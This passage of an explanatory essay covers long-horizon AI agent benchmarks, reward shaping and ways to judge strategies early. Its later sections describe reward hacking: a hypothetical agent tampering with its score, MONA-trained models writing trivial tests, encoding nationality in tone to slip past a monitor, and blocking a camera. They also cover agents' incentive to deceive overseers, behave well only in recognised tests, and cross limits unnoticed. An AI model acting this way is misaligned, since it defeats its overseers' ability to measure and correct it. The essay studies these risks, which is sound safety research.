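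The ranking is uncertain because each model had only three runs and the table shows only the best one. GPT-5.6 Sol comes second even though it went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs. The rule-based program had an advantage over the models because the researchers tried 24 versions under the same random conditions used for the final score, then reported the best one. They also gave it the most effective advertising channels, which the models had to discover for themselves. Its success shows that a fixed strategy that keeps investing can do very well in this simulation, but not that anyone could have picked that strategy in advance.

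The harness also affected the results greatly, even with the same model and the same 500 days. When Claude Fable 5 ran in Claude Code, a harness built for programming, it took fewer turns per simulated day and earned less. StoreBench used Claude Code for its year-long runs and a different harness for the short ones, so some of the change in its ranking may be due to the harness rather than the length of the run.

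The type of business also matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro led StoreBench over both a month and a year, but it went bankrupt by day 160 in all three CEO-BENCH runs. A short test on the task an agent will be used for may therefore be a better guide than a long test on a different task.

### When early investment pays late

*SidConArena* illustrated the failure to invest early with a single game. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to check how well early rankings predict late ones. In it, 15 AI models manage football clubs over 20 simulated years. The models buy players, negotiate contracts, and spend on facilities and youth training that take years to produce benefits. The score combines trophies, growth in the club's value and the value of its players.

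The researchers published what each model would have scored if the game had ended after 5, 10 or 15 years. In one simulated world, the rank correlation between the models' order at that point and their final order was 0.19 after 5 years, 0.48 after 10 and 0.78 after 15. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after 5 and 10 years but finished 12th. Claude Fable 5, the eventual winner, was fifth after 5 years.

In that world, each model competed against scripted opponents. When the researchers put all 15 models in one league, the order after 5 years was a much better guide to the final order, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Claude Fable 5 was already first and stayed there, while Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 10th to second. Each figure comes from a single simulated world, so chance could account for some of the difference.

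The correlation of 0.19 could also be low because 5 years was too short for the models' scores to spread out. This can make a test rank models badly even without delayed payoffs. After 5 years, 12 of the 15 models had scores within 8 points of one another, so small events could easily reorder them. By year 20, the gap between best and worst was 37 points.

The timing of models' investments in facilities predicted their final scores to some extent, but the amount did not. Higher-scoring models tended to reduce spending on facilities and youth in the last four years, when there was little time left to benefit. Claude Fable 5 cut these investment actions from 2.4 to 0.8 per season, while Gemini 3.5 Flash increased them from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building in year 19.

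Holding idle cash was safe in each season, but models that held more of it also tended to score lower over 20 years. In the shared league, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in its notes that it should spend its reserves on better players, but it finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent. The pattern is a correlation among 15 models, so it does not establish that spending the money would have raised a particular model's score.

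### Skills that a short test can miss

People often use short tests to measure separate skills, such as bargaining or spotting fraud, assuming that an agent with those skills will do well overall. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on running up to four online shops for a simulated year, in which about a quarter of suppliers were dishonest. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning 100,000 yuan into about 1.43 million, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. A developer who had screened the models on that skill would probably have rejected it. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but only average at making money.

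The result shows only that the separate scores predicted profit poorly. Avoiding fraud still matters, because a business might reasonably refuse to use an agent that pays dishonest suppliers, however much profit it makes.

A long test should also be useful because it gives agents a chance to learn from experience, but most models in this one made little use of it. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same product from the same honest supplier, and 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting lower prices as the year went on. For those models, a one-month test might have measured this skill nearly as well as a year-long one.

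### Trading agents and short winning runs

It can take many years of returns to prove that an AI agent has a modest edge in trading shares, a problem familiar to clients of fund managers. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six AI models in 91 runs over three periods of the American stock market: a crash and recovery in 2020, a falling market in 2022 and a rising one in 2026. Every five trading days, each agent read prices and news and could buy or sell shares in 56 large companies.

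Two runs of the same model on the same market ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, only because of random variation. If six equally good models ran once each with that much variation, the best would finish about 12 points ahead of the worst. A leaderboard with one run per model could therefore show a clear winner even if all the models were equally good.

Wang also separated the return an agent earned by choosing particular shares from the return it would have earned by holding the market or common types of shares. Holding the market or common types of shares accounted for 78% of the total return in the median run. The return from choosing particular shares was not statistically significant in any run. To check the decisions directly, Wang compared each one with the same decision applied to a random company in the same industry on the same day. The agents' average decision ranked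 at the 54th percentile, where 50 means no skill, and Wang concluded that the agents had done no better than chance.

In a rising market, a short test can favour whichever agent holds the most shares. Telling one model to keep 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain reduced its average holding of shares by 30 percentage points and its largest loss by about 9 points. The instruction made the agent more cautious but no better at choosing companies. It could have lowered the agent's score on a test in a rising market and raised it in a falling one.

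Longer tests don't easily solve the problem, because models may remember the past. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with what had happened. For the period after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, and zero could not be ruled out. A test that avoids such memories can cover only the months after the training data ended, which is too short a period to measure skill reliably.

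Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, extended earlier tests of LLM investing agents to two decades and more than 100 companies. The advantages that earlier studies had reported over short periods largely disappeared. The agents were too cautious when the market rose and took too much risk when it fell. If the agents' memory of those years affected the results, it should have helped them, which makes their poor performance more convincing. The retest also included companies that the earlier studies had left out, so the shorter periods may not have been the only reason the agents had looked good.

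### Long tasks and late payoffs

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a widely quoted measure called the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, where length means how long the task would take a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months. In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The range was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to test the model well. Developers have released stronger models since then.

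METR's time horizon measures how much work a task involves, so a model with a long time horizon isn't necessarily good at waiting for results. A programming job might take a person two days, but a computer could check the result within a minute. The effect of a price on customers may not be clear for months, even though setting it takes a minute. A model could be excellent at the programming job and still drop a good pricing strategy after the first bad week.

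The same distinction applies to simulations of similar length. Chen and colleagues compare CEO-BENCH with Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Once Claude Fable 5 had found suppliers and products that worked, its average balance in Vending-Bench 2 grew fairly steadily from $500 to about $5,700. In its best CEO-BENCH run, the same model lost more than a third of its money in the first month and had several large falls later, but it finished with more than 12 times its starting money. A review after a few months would therefore be much safer for the vending business than for the software company.

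## Can a strategy be judged before its outcome is known?

After three weeks, strategy B from the worked example and strategy C, which never recovers, have both lost 6 points, so a judge who looks only at points cannot tell them apart. A judge who also can't wait until week 11 needs other information to give an *interim score*, a score given before the final result is known. That information can come from simulated consequences, like those Liang and colleagues showed to raters. Judges can also reward signs of progress, predict the result from early measurements, check individual steps and decisions, or compare a strategy's early results with a forecast its backers made at the start.

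### Rewards for progress

Developers often add extra rewards for progress towards a late payoff, a practice called *reward shaping*, but badly chosen rewards teach the wrong strategy. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of university slides, describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each move costs 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so a program that does this forever will outscore one that reaches the goal.

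The slides explain the solution that Ng, Harada and Russell published in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Developers choose a function Φ, called a *potential*, that rates how good each situation is. To the reward for each step they add

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation),

where γ is the discount factor. In the bicycle example, without discounting, moving forward now adds 3 points and moving back takes 3 away. The round trip costs 2 points, as it did before anyone added a bonus.

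The terms cancel along any path. Over three steps without discounting, they add up to

[Φ₁ − Φ₀] + [Φ₂ − Φ₁] + [Φ₃ − Φ₂] = Φ₃ − Φ₀.

If developers set Φ to zero at the end of the task, only −Φ₀ remains, which the program can't change. Every strategy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best strategy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of bonus based on moves between situations is safe in every task. Another kind might still be safe in a particular task if developers know enough about that task.

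Suppose a developer believes that each of B's first ten weeks builds something worth 5 points, such as trained staff. Φ then rises from 0 to 50 by week ten and stays there until the year ends. Strategy A builds nothing, so its rewards don't change.

| Weeks | B's original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | −2 a week | +5 a week | +3 a week |
| 11 to 51 | +4 a week | 0 | +4 a week |
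| 52 | +4 | −50 | −46 |
| Whole year | 148 | 0 | 148 |

B now beats A from the first week, by 3 points to 1, and B's total for the year is still 148. If the developer wrongly gave C the same potential, C would also earn 3 points a week for ten weeks, but its total for the year would still be −104. So a wrong potential can mislead the program for a while without changing which strategy is best over the year.

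This protection depends on the final deduction. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that developers must also make this deduction when they cut an episode short. If episodes last ten weeks, B earns 3 points in each of the first nine weeks and −47 in the tenth, for a total of −20. The program therefore learns A, as it would without shaping. Safe shaping helps a program find the best strategy sooner, but it cannot replace rewards that come after the episode ends.

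A developer could deliberately skip the deduction, which would give B 30 points after ten weeks and A 10. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) explains that the program is then solving a different problem from the original one. That is the purpose here, because the 50 points left over stand in for B's later gains, much like the estimates that Pardo and colleagues added at time limits. But if the developer had misjudged C, it would also score 30, and no later reward would correct the mistake.

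The ideal potential of a situation is the most that anyone could still earn from it. When this potential is used for scoring, every step of the best strategy scores zero and every mistake scores below zero. The size of the penalty for a mistake equals the regret that Knox and colleagues used to explain raters' choices. Developers rarely know this potential, because anyone who did would already know the best strategy.

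Even the ideal potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko gave it to a program that had to cross a 25-by-25 grid. The program learned quickly when its initial estimate for every action was zero, but when the estimates started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too low, the first poor action the program tries looks better than any it hasn't tried, so the program keeps repeating it.

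Developers can revise the potential during training as they learn more about what B is building. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the terms still cancel if developers subtract the same value when the program leaves a situation that they added when it entered. Programs that learn from stored experience can break this rule by updating only one of the two values.

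### Predicting the result from early measurements

Records of similar strategies that have already run to the end can help estimate what an early position is worth. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines data from a new experiment, which has only early measurements, with data from earlier cases, which have the same measurements and the final results. The researchers use the earlier cases to work out how the early measurements predict the final result, then apply that prediction to everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

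Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which was already known to have raised the average share of people in work over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They set those long-term results aside and built the prediction from data on 13,725 people in three other parts of California. The table compares the predicted effects with the average effect measured so far.

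| Quarters of data | Effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After a year and a half, the index was close to the nine-year result, while the effect measured so far was nearly twice as large. Riverside had urged people to take any job they could find, and the early gains faded. The index therefore lowered an early result that overstated the long-run effect, which is the opposite of the error that threatens B.

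Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they already knew the long-term outcome. Someone using the method on a new programme would not know whether to believe the estimate of 4.2 points after three quarters or the estimate of 6.1 after six.

The method relies on three assumptions:

- The treated and untreated groups are comparable, which random assignment ensures.
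- The early measurements capture every route by which the treatment affects the final result. This is called *surrogacy*.
- The same early measurements predict the same final result in both sets of data. This is called *comparability*.

Athey and colleagues could test these assumptions because they had results that are missing from the data the method normally uses. With six quarters of data, they found no clear violation of surrogacy, but comparability failed. The estimate was still good. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data would have been consistent with any effect between −18.6 and 12.4 points, so much of the apparent precision came from the assumptions.

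Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the method on nine trials in poorer countries, with results measured 5 to 20 years after treatments such as cash grants and deworming. On average, it underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations. They suggest this is partly because the early measurements missed some of the ways the treatments worked. B would be underestimated in a similar way if nobody measured what it was building.

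Predictions based on early figures can also be too high. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) considers what happens when further investments follow good early figures. The prediction counts the growth caused by those investments as an effect of the early figures, so it overestimates the long-term effect of the next treatment that improves those figures.

The method also cannot help an organisation that always cancels strategies like B in week ten, because it has no record of late gains to base predictions on.

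### When early and final results disagree

An early measure can even improve while the final result gets worse, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict sales. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in buying. A misleading advertisement can attract more clicks without making anyone more interested. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a related problem, in which a hidden factor affects both the early measure and the final one. Keen users may spend more time on a website and also keep using it for longer, but a change that increases the time people spend there doesn't necessarily make them keener.

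The early effects of a change to an online platform can later reverse. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, describes several cases. Facebook gave a random group of users a version of its ranking with fewer checks on quality. After a month they were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy". Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, and a review at that point would have counted against the change, but by three months watch time had risen above that of a comparison group.

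The experts nevertheless thought that such reversals were rare and that published accounts exaggerate how common they are, because reversals make better stories. They expected them mainly in changes to content quality, in some pricing tests, and in games that get more money out of players but drive them away. They also found it hard to improve on using the early value of the measure they cared about. In the Riverside test, that value was far too large but in the right direction, which may be all a company needs to decide whether to launch something.

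*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compares predictions from early data with the results after two months for 200 tests at Netflix. They agreed about 95% of the time, but a rule that never found an effect would have agreed 79% of the time, because about 79% of the two-month results showed no clear effect. If Netflix had launched every change with a clearly positive prediction, it would have missed 35% of the changes that the two-month results supported, and about 21% of its launches would have lacked that support. Two months is also a short horizon, since the Facebook example took longer to reverse.

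Using early figures without a prediction can also work badly. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of deciding which customers to target and found that choosing them by the effect on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing approach. However, a surrogate index closely matched the measured effect on 18-month revenue.

### Judging the steps

A judge can also examine how an agent is working before there is a result to measure. A *process reward model* scores each step of an attempt, such as a line of a proof or a command typed by an AI agent. Developers can train one on people's ratings of individual steps, or on how often the agent succeeds when it continues from each step many times. Sometimes they skip this training and ask an existing language model to judge the steps.

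A step score is still a prediction. Zhang argues that it is not reliable evidence of a step's real effect until someone checks it against what happens when the agent continues from that step or takes a different one. Such checks are often unavailable. Of the 42 credit-assignment methods that Zhang examined in full, 32 had to deal with intermediate steps that nobody could reliably mark as right or wrong. Liu and colleagues also found that learned estimates ranked actions little better than chance when the outcome was far away. This is a further reason for caution, because a judge would help most at early steps.

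Judges can reject correct steps because the steps are unusual. Suppose only one unusual step in ten is sound. A judge that rejects every unusual step is right in 90% of those cases but blocks every new idea that works. Its overall accuracy would look good, so developers need to measure its accuracy separately on unusual steps that later succeeded.

Scores based on the agent's own success rate can have the same effect. In the earlier software example, a process reward model trained on such scores would give a low score to reading the error log as long as the agent was bad at tracing faults.

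A judge's small errors also build up over long tasks. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one step in 33% of flawless 20-step attempts and 87% of flawless 100-step attempts. Requiring every step to pass would therefore penalise long strategies. Giving a point for each approved step instead would let an agent earn more by adding unnecessary steps, like the bicycle going back and forth. Developers can avoid this by using the judge's rating of each position as the potential Φ, so that a step earns only the change in the rating.

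Judging an agent by its stated reasons is no safer. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that traded cryptocurrency with borrowed funds, mostly in simulated accounts. The researchers tried to make the agents state how far the price could move before the exchange would force them to close a position. Agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but their positions stayed the same size. Forced closures were more common among agents that stated the distance (5.8%) than among the rest (1.2%). This doesn't show that stating the risk caused the losses, but a judge who gave marks for stating it would have favoured the agents more likely to suffer them.

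### Scoring many decisions separately

A year of trading gives only one yearly return but may contain hundreds of decisions. Dividing that return among the decisions to score them separately adds no evidence by itself.

Suppose a fund manager makes 100 independent decisions of equal size each year, each with an average gain equal to 5% of its standard deviation. Together they give an annual information ratio of 0.5. Reaching an expected t-statistic of 2 takes 1,600 decisions, or 16 years, which is as long as it takes using annual returns.

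Separate scoring helps if it removes noise unrelated to the decision, as Wang's comparison of AI agents' trades with random alternatives did. If such a comparison halved the standard deviation in the example, the manager would need 400 decisions, or four years.

A strategy is also easier to judge when the judge can get more decisions without waiting. Barton and colleagues recorded 416 real trading situations and gave the same ones to several leading AI models. They could not tell which models made better decisions, but some models chose much more consistently than others. A tester can replay such situations in days, whereas the fund manager's clients have to wait for new ones.

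Separate scores can also help show where a strategy goes wrong. Barton and colleagues' agents lost money overall, yet 43% of their positions were at least 3% ahead at some point in the first 24 hours. Nearly half of those positions still closed at a loss. This suggests poor decisions about when to sell, though in such volatile markets even randomly chosen positions would often be ahead for a while.

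Extra decisions are worth much less when they tend to succeed or fail together. If every pair of *n* decisions has a correlation of ρ, they contain as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent decisions. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 decisions are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of decisions is ever worth more than ten. In another of the systems that Barton and colleagues studied, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. All the accounts used the same AI model, so counting those purchases as 1,544 separate tests of its judgement would greatly overstate the evidence. The researchers grouped results by day when calculating their margins of error.

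Decisions can also depend on each other because they produce a gain only in combination. A judge who scores each of B's first ten weeks by its own result gets ten separate scores of −2 and becomes more confident in the wrong answer. To judge B correctly, the score must also count what the weekly decisions build together.

### Tests fixed in advance

The backers of a failing strategy can usually explain away a bad score, whichever score a judge uses. This is harder if they state at the start what the strategy should show and by when, how much it might lose along the way, and what result would prove them wrong. This forecast protects B from a judge who panics at an expected loss, and it stops C's backers from inventing a new excuse each month.

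Researchers have to commit to a strategy before they see its results. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that none fully dealt with the bias that comes from choosing an agent's settings after comparing results. One study, of a system called FinMem, gave the agent whichever risk setting earned the most during the test itself, then repeated the trials five times. Repeating trials shows how much the results vary by chance, but it does not remove the advantage of having picked the setting after seeing the results.

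Suppose that B's weekly results vary randomly around their expected values, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Its backers could agree to this test before they start:

| When | What B should show | Backers give up if |
|---|---|---|
| End of week 5 | Half of the planned capacity works | An outside inspector finds less than half |
| Weeks 1 to 10 | A total loss of about 20 points | The total loss exceeds 40 points |
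| End of week 14 | About 16 points earned since week 10 | It has earned fewer than 4 points since week 10 |

The loss limit allows for bad luck, so B would breach it only about 2% of the time. It does little to identify C, which is expected to lose the same 20 points as B. The week-14 check distinguishes the two. Over those four weeks, B should earn 16 points and C should lose 8, with a standard deviation of 6. The pass mark of 4 is halfway between them, so B has about a 2.3% chance of failing and C has the same chance of passing. A would also have earned 4 points in those four weeks.

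With only the week-14 check, the untried strategy is worth choosing over A if it has more than about a 32% chance of being B. If there were also an inspection in week five that B always passed and C always failed, a judge could drop C after losing only 15 points relative to A, and the threshold would fall to about 14%. A good measure of what B is building is therefore useful even if nobody can yet estimate how much that capacity will be worth. But the people running the strategy may learn to satisfy the inspector without building anything useful, so the inspector should test whether the capacity works rather than count how much they spent on it.

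Backers must not be able to keep moving the deadline. If they could repeat the four-week check until the year ended, C would have ten chances and would pass at least one of them about 21% of the time. Each extra four weeks with C would also yield 12 fewer points than four weeks with A. Backers may have good reasons to revise a forecast, such as a supplier going bankrupt, but they should record the new forecast before they see the next results and accept that the old one failed.

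A fixed test can still reject a successful strategy if its gains come later than predicted. If B's gains began in week 15 instead of week 11, it would almost certainly fail the week-14 check, even though it would finish the year with 124 points to A's 52. Backers who are unsure of the date can ask at the start for a later check, but they should then have to show that the strategy is worth the risk of a larger loss if it turns out to be C.

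## What are the risks of training AI on distant outcomes?

Rewarding an AI for the whole year's total could let it learn strategy B from the worked example, which short evaluation windows can lead people to drop. But the AI could also learn any other strategy that produces the same scores, including one that tampers with them. Suppose an agent using strategy D actually loses 2 points a week all year, but uses the first ten weeks to gain control of the scoring. From week 11, its recorded score rises by 4 points a week.

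| Strategy | Recorded total for the year | Real total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 52 |
| B | 148 | 148 |
| D | 148 | −104 |

D's record matches B's in every week, so waiting longer will never tell them apart. Better credit assignment would make the problem worse, because it would credit D's false gains to the ten weeks that made them possible. A program that counted only one week's points at a time would learn neither B nor D.

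*Reward hacking* is when an AI earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hacks that take a single step from those that need several. D needs several because no single week's action is enough to produce the false gains.

### Long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that *long-term planning agents*, AI systems that plan towards distant goals, have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. Even an agent using B could have this incentive. At the end of week ten it still has 168 points to earn, so it can expect a higher total if nobody can stop it.

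Cohen and colleagues also think that testing is unlikely to reveal these tendencies in sufficiently capable agents. That is plausible, because an agent with a reason to deceive its overseers also has a reason to behave well in any test it recognises. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build such agents, should strictly control the resources needed to build them, and should make reporting mandatory.

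If they are right about testing, a clean test record is as poor a guide to an agent's safety as D's record is to its profits, so a developer could not earn an exemption from a ban by passing more tests. But the argument establishes only that the incentive exists, not how often training produces agents that act on it. A ban would also rule out any good strategies that only the banned agents could find.

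### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for a way to train agents on long tasks without rewarding them for distant outcomes. They call it *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. An ordinary reinforcement learning program learns to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term with a person's or another model's judgement:

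reward now + overseer's approval.

Suppose the agent acts in week 1. The overseer estimates how much the action improves the agent's later prospects, without waiting to see what happens. The program adds this estimate to the week's points and adjusts only how the agent behaves in that situation. If the agent gains 4 points in week 11, the program credits them only to the action in week 11. This amounts to a discount factor of 0, which Knox and Stone used when they relied on human trainers to look ahead.

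In week one, A earns 1 point and B loses 2, so the program learns B only if the overseer rates B more than 3 points above A. The true difference is 6, because each week of building done now allows one more week at +4 instead of −2 before the year ends. The overseer can underestimate this difference by almost half and the program will still learn B.

D needs the same 3 points of approval, and an overseer who sees no benefit in what the agent is doing will not give them. MONA can therefore block D even if nobody recognises it as a hack, whereas under ordinary training the overseer would have to notice the tampering and penalise it.

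Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer with its current action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives the agent an incentive to control its current situation and reward but no later ones, while ordinary training gives it an incentive to control everything up to the end of the episode. MONA therefore does nothing to prevent flattery, which takes only one step. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent will never carry out a longer hack, since the agent may have picked up the tendency elsewhere.

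### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, each designed to contain a multi-step hack. Both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards affected how the agent learned to take earlier steps.

In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming task and then wrote the program. It earned one reward if the tests were valid and correct, and another for the share its program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

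MONA lost only the reward for passing easy tests here. The result held across ten runs of each method. However, the researchers had told the model to program badly at the start so that training had something to improve, and they believe this affected what it learned in ways that are hard to trace.

In the second setting, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based only on the rewritten text. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone. In one case, it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never triggered.

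To check that nationality was affecting the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. MONA training lowered measured accuracy because the model reached only about the best score possible without using nationality, but the designers had intended that limit.

The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still conveyed nationality indirectly. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

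In the third setting, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid had to push a box into a hole. Each box in the hole added 1 point, and each step subtracted 0.01. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to earn the point only once. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box and earned about half of the possible reward.

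In Camera Dropbox, the researchers also varied the quality of the overseer's foresight. When they added random errors to the overseer's approval, the fully myopic agent did the task less reliably. Letting the agent count rewards a few steps ahead, but no further, restored good performance without the hack, though the hack returned when they extended the horizon too far.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

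An overseer who cannot predict what an action will lead to might simulate the outcome instead. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each rewritten application, and used the result as approval for the rewriting. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the fixed model to make higher-scoring decisions.

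This complicates the case for the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues used. Their method requires that the assistant's words cannot influence the simulated outcome. The loan test broke that condition because the fixed model read what the agent had written, so the two results are compatible. But the condition may be hard to meet in longer tasks. A simulation that included D's control of the scoring would give D as high a score as B.

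Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, overseers ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out anything they could not carry out. They could instead ask whether it would help the agent, without watching what the agent does next. The researchers expect that this will often be the right choice, since judging a plan is usually easier than making one.

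Overseers could also have a market or a research team make the prediction. That would allow more strategies, but traders might foresee that a hidden hint will lead to a high score and bid accordingly, without mentioning the hint. If overseers wait for the real outcome and use it to approve each step, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

In a follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval with learned approval. Heath trained one simple model to predict whether the agent would do the task as intended and another to predict whether it would hack, then used the difference between the two predictions as approval. The table compares Heath's best reported run with results that the original researchers released for a neural-network agent.

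| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it seldom did the task either. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the lack of hacking may reflect weak training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. Longer training could improve the agent's work or bring the hack back.

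### Can an overseer supply the foresight?

Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic of myopic training, questioned its value in 2020 because somebody still has to predict the future. Under ordinary training, a developer can wait to reward an agent for sending an email until a helpful reply arrives. With myopic training, the overseer must judge the email before anyone has answered it. To train a Go program this way, developers would need to know how good each move is, whereas ordinary training lets them simply reward wins.

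Accurate approval may also bring back the incentives that it was meant to remove. For any approval score there is an ordinary reward that makes the same strategy best:

reward = approval of this action − γ × highest approval available next.

Suppose an overseer scores each action in week one by the highest total for the year still possible after taking it, without discounting. B gets 148 and A gets 145. After a week of B, the highest approval available is 150, so the equivalent reward for B is 148 − 150 = −2. After a week of A, the highest is 144, so the equivalent reward for A is 145 − 144 = 1. These rewards are the same as the original weekly points. An agent that can work out B's later gains will do well under either method, so myopic training may still produce an agent that thinks ahead.

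The same objection applies to manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to end it with propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book, and the imagined propaganda might be persuasive too. If the overseer's predictions are too vague to be persuasive, they may also be too vague to teach the agent to write a good novel. On this view, myopic training can't be both safe and useful.

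Rohin Shah, senior author of *MONA*, accepts that an agent trained this way may still think ahead, but argues that small errors matter less than they do when training on distant outcomes. If a reward for distant outcomes is slightly wrong, a disastrous strategy can score highest, because the agent can pursue the reward by any route. A small error in an approval score is less likely to have this effect, since the overseer would have to approve of the actions that lead to the disaster. Critics reply that an attentive overseer could penalise the same actions under ordinary training.

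That answer assumes the overseer notices. The formula also assumes the agent cannot influence the scoring, and D depends on influencing it. Ngo doubted that an agent would accidentally find a way to tamper with its training. The three tests weaken this objection for simple hacks, because agents found them during ordinary training. However, the researchers had built settings in which such hacks were possible. Hacks that are both hidden and disastrous may be much rarer, and some safety researchers would rather put the effort into monitoring or using weaker models.

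The tests do less to address the objection about the overseer's ability, because no overseer in the three settings had to judge an action whose benefits it couldn't understand. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated the approval from a strategy that already did the task correctly. Defenders suggest making the overseer more capable than the agent, for example by having AI systems argue for and against each action before a human judge. Heath's pilot suggests that building a good overseer may be the hardest part.

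### Correct strategies that look wrong

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to top players, but after the game they understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a move would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, to learn with MONA, because an overseer would not have approved of it at the time.

MONA relies on the overseer's foresight, rather than a long evaluation window, to credit strategies that help later. If the overseer thinks that a week of B is worth only 2 points more to the future than a week of A, B scores 0 in week one and A scores 1, so the program learns A. Ordinary training on the year's total would eventually correct this mistake if the program tried B often enough. MONA never credits later gains to earlier actions, so an overseer who misjudges B will keep punishing it.

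Overseers can ask the agent to explain an action before they score it. The agent might then give a forecast like those in the previous section, saying when B's gains should begin and what it will have built by then. This would help when a strategy is correct but unfamiliar. However, Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations also make single-step hacks more likely, because an agent can earn approval by being persuasive.

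### Persistence and obstacles

An agent that gives up after a few bad weeks cannot carry out a strategy that starts badly but works in the long run. But training it to keep going can also teach it to push past limits that people set on purpose. Suppose an agent meets one obstacle in every attempt, and 80% of these obstacles are faults it should work around, while 20% are limits it should respect. If the agent always pushes on, it finishes 70% of its attempts. If it stops at the limits, it finishes 56%, so training that rewards only finished attempts would favor ignoring the limits.

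A score that counts only finished tasks favours an agent that ignores limits. Developers can deduct points when the agent crosses a limit, but if they notice only half of the crossings, the deduction must be more than 1.4 times the reward for finishing. Crossings they miss still earn the full reward, so training may favour crossings that are hard to notice.

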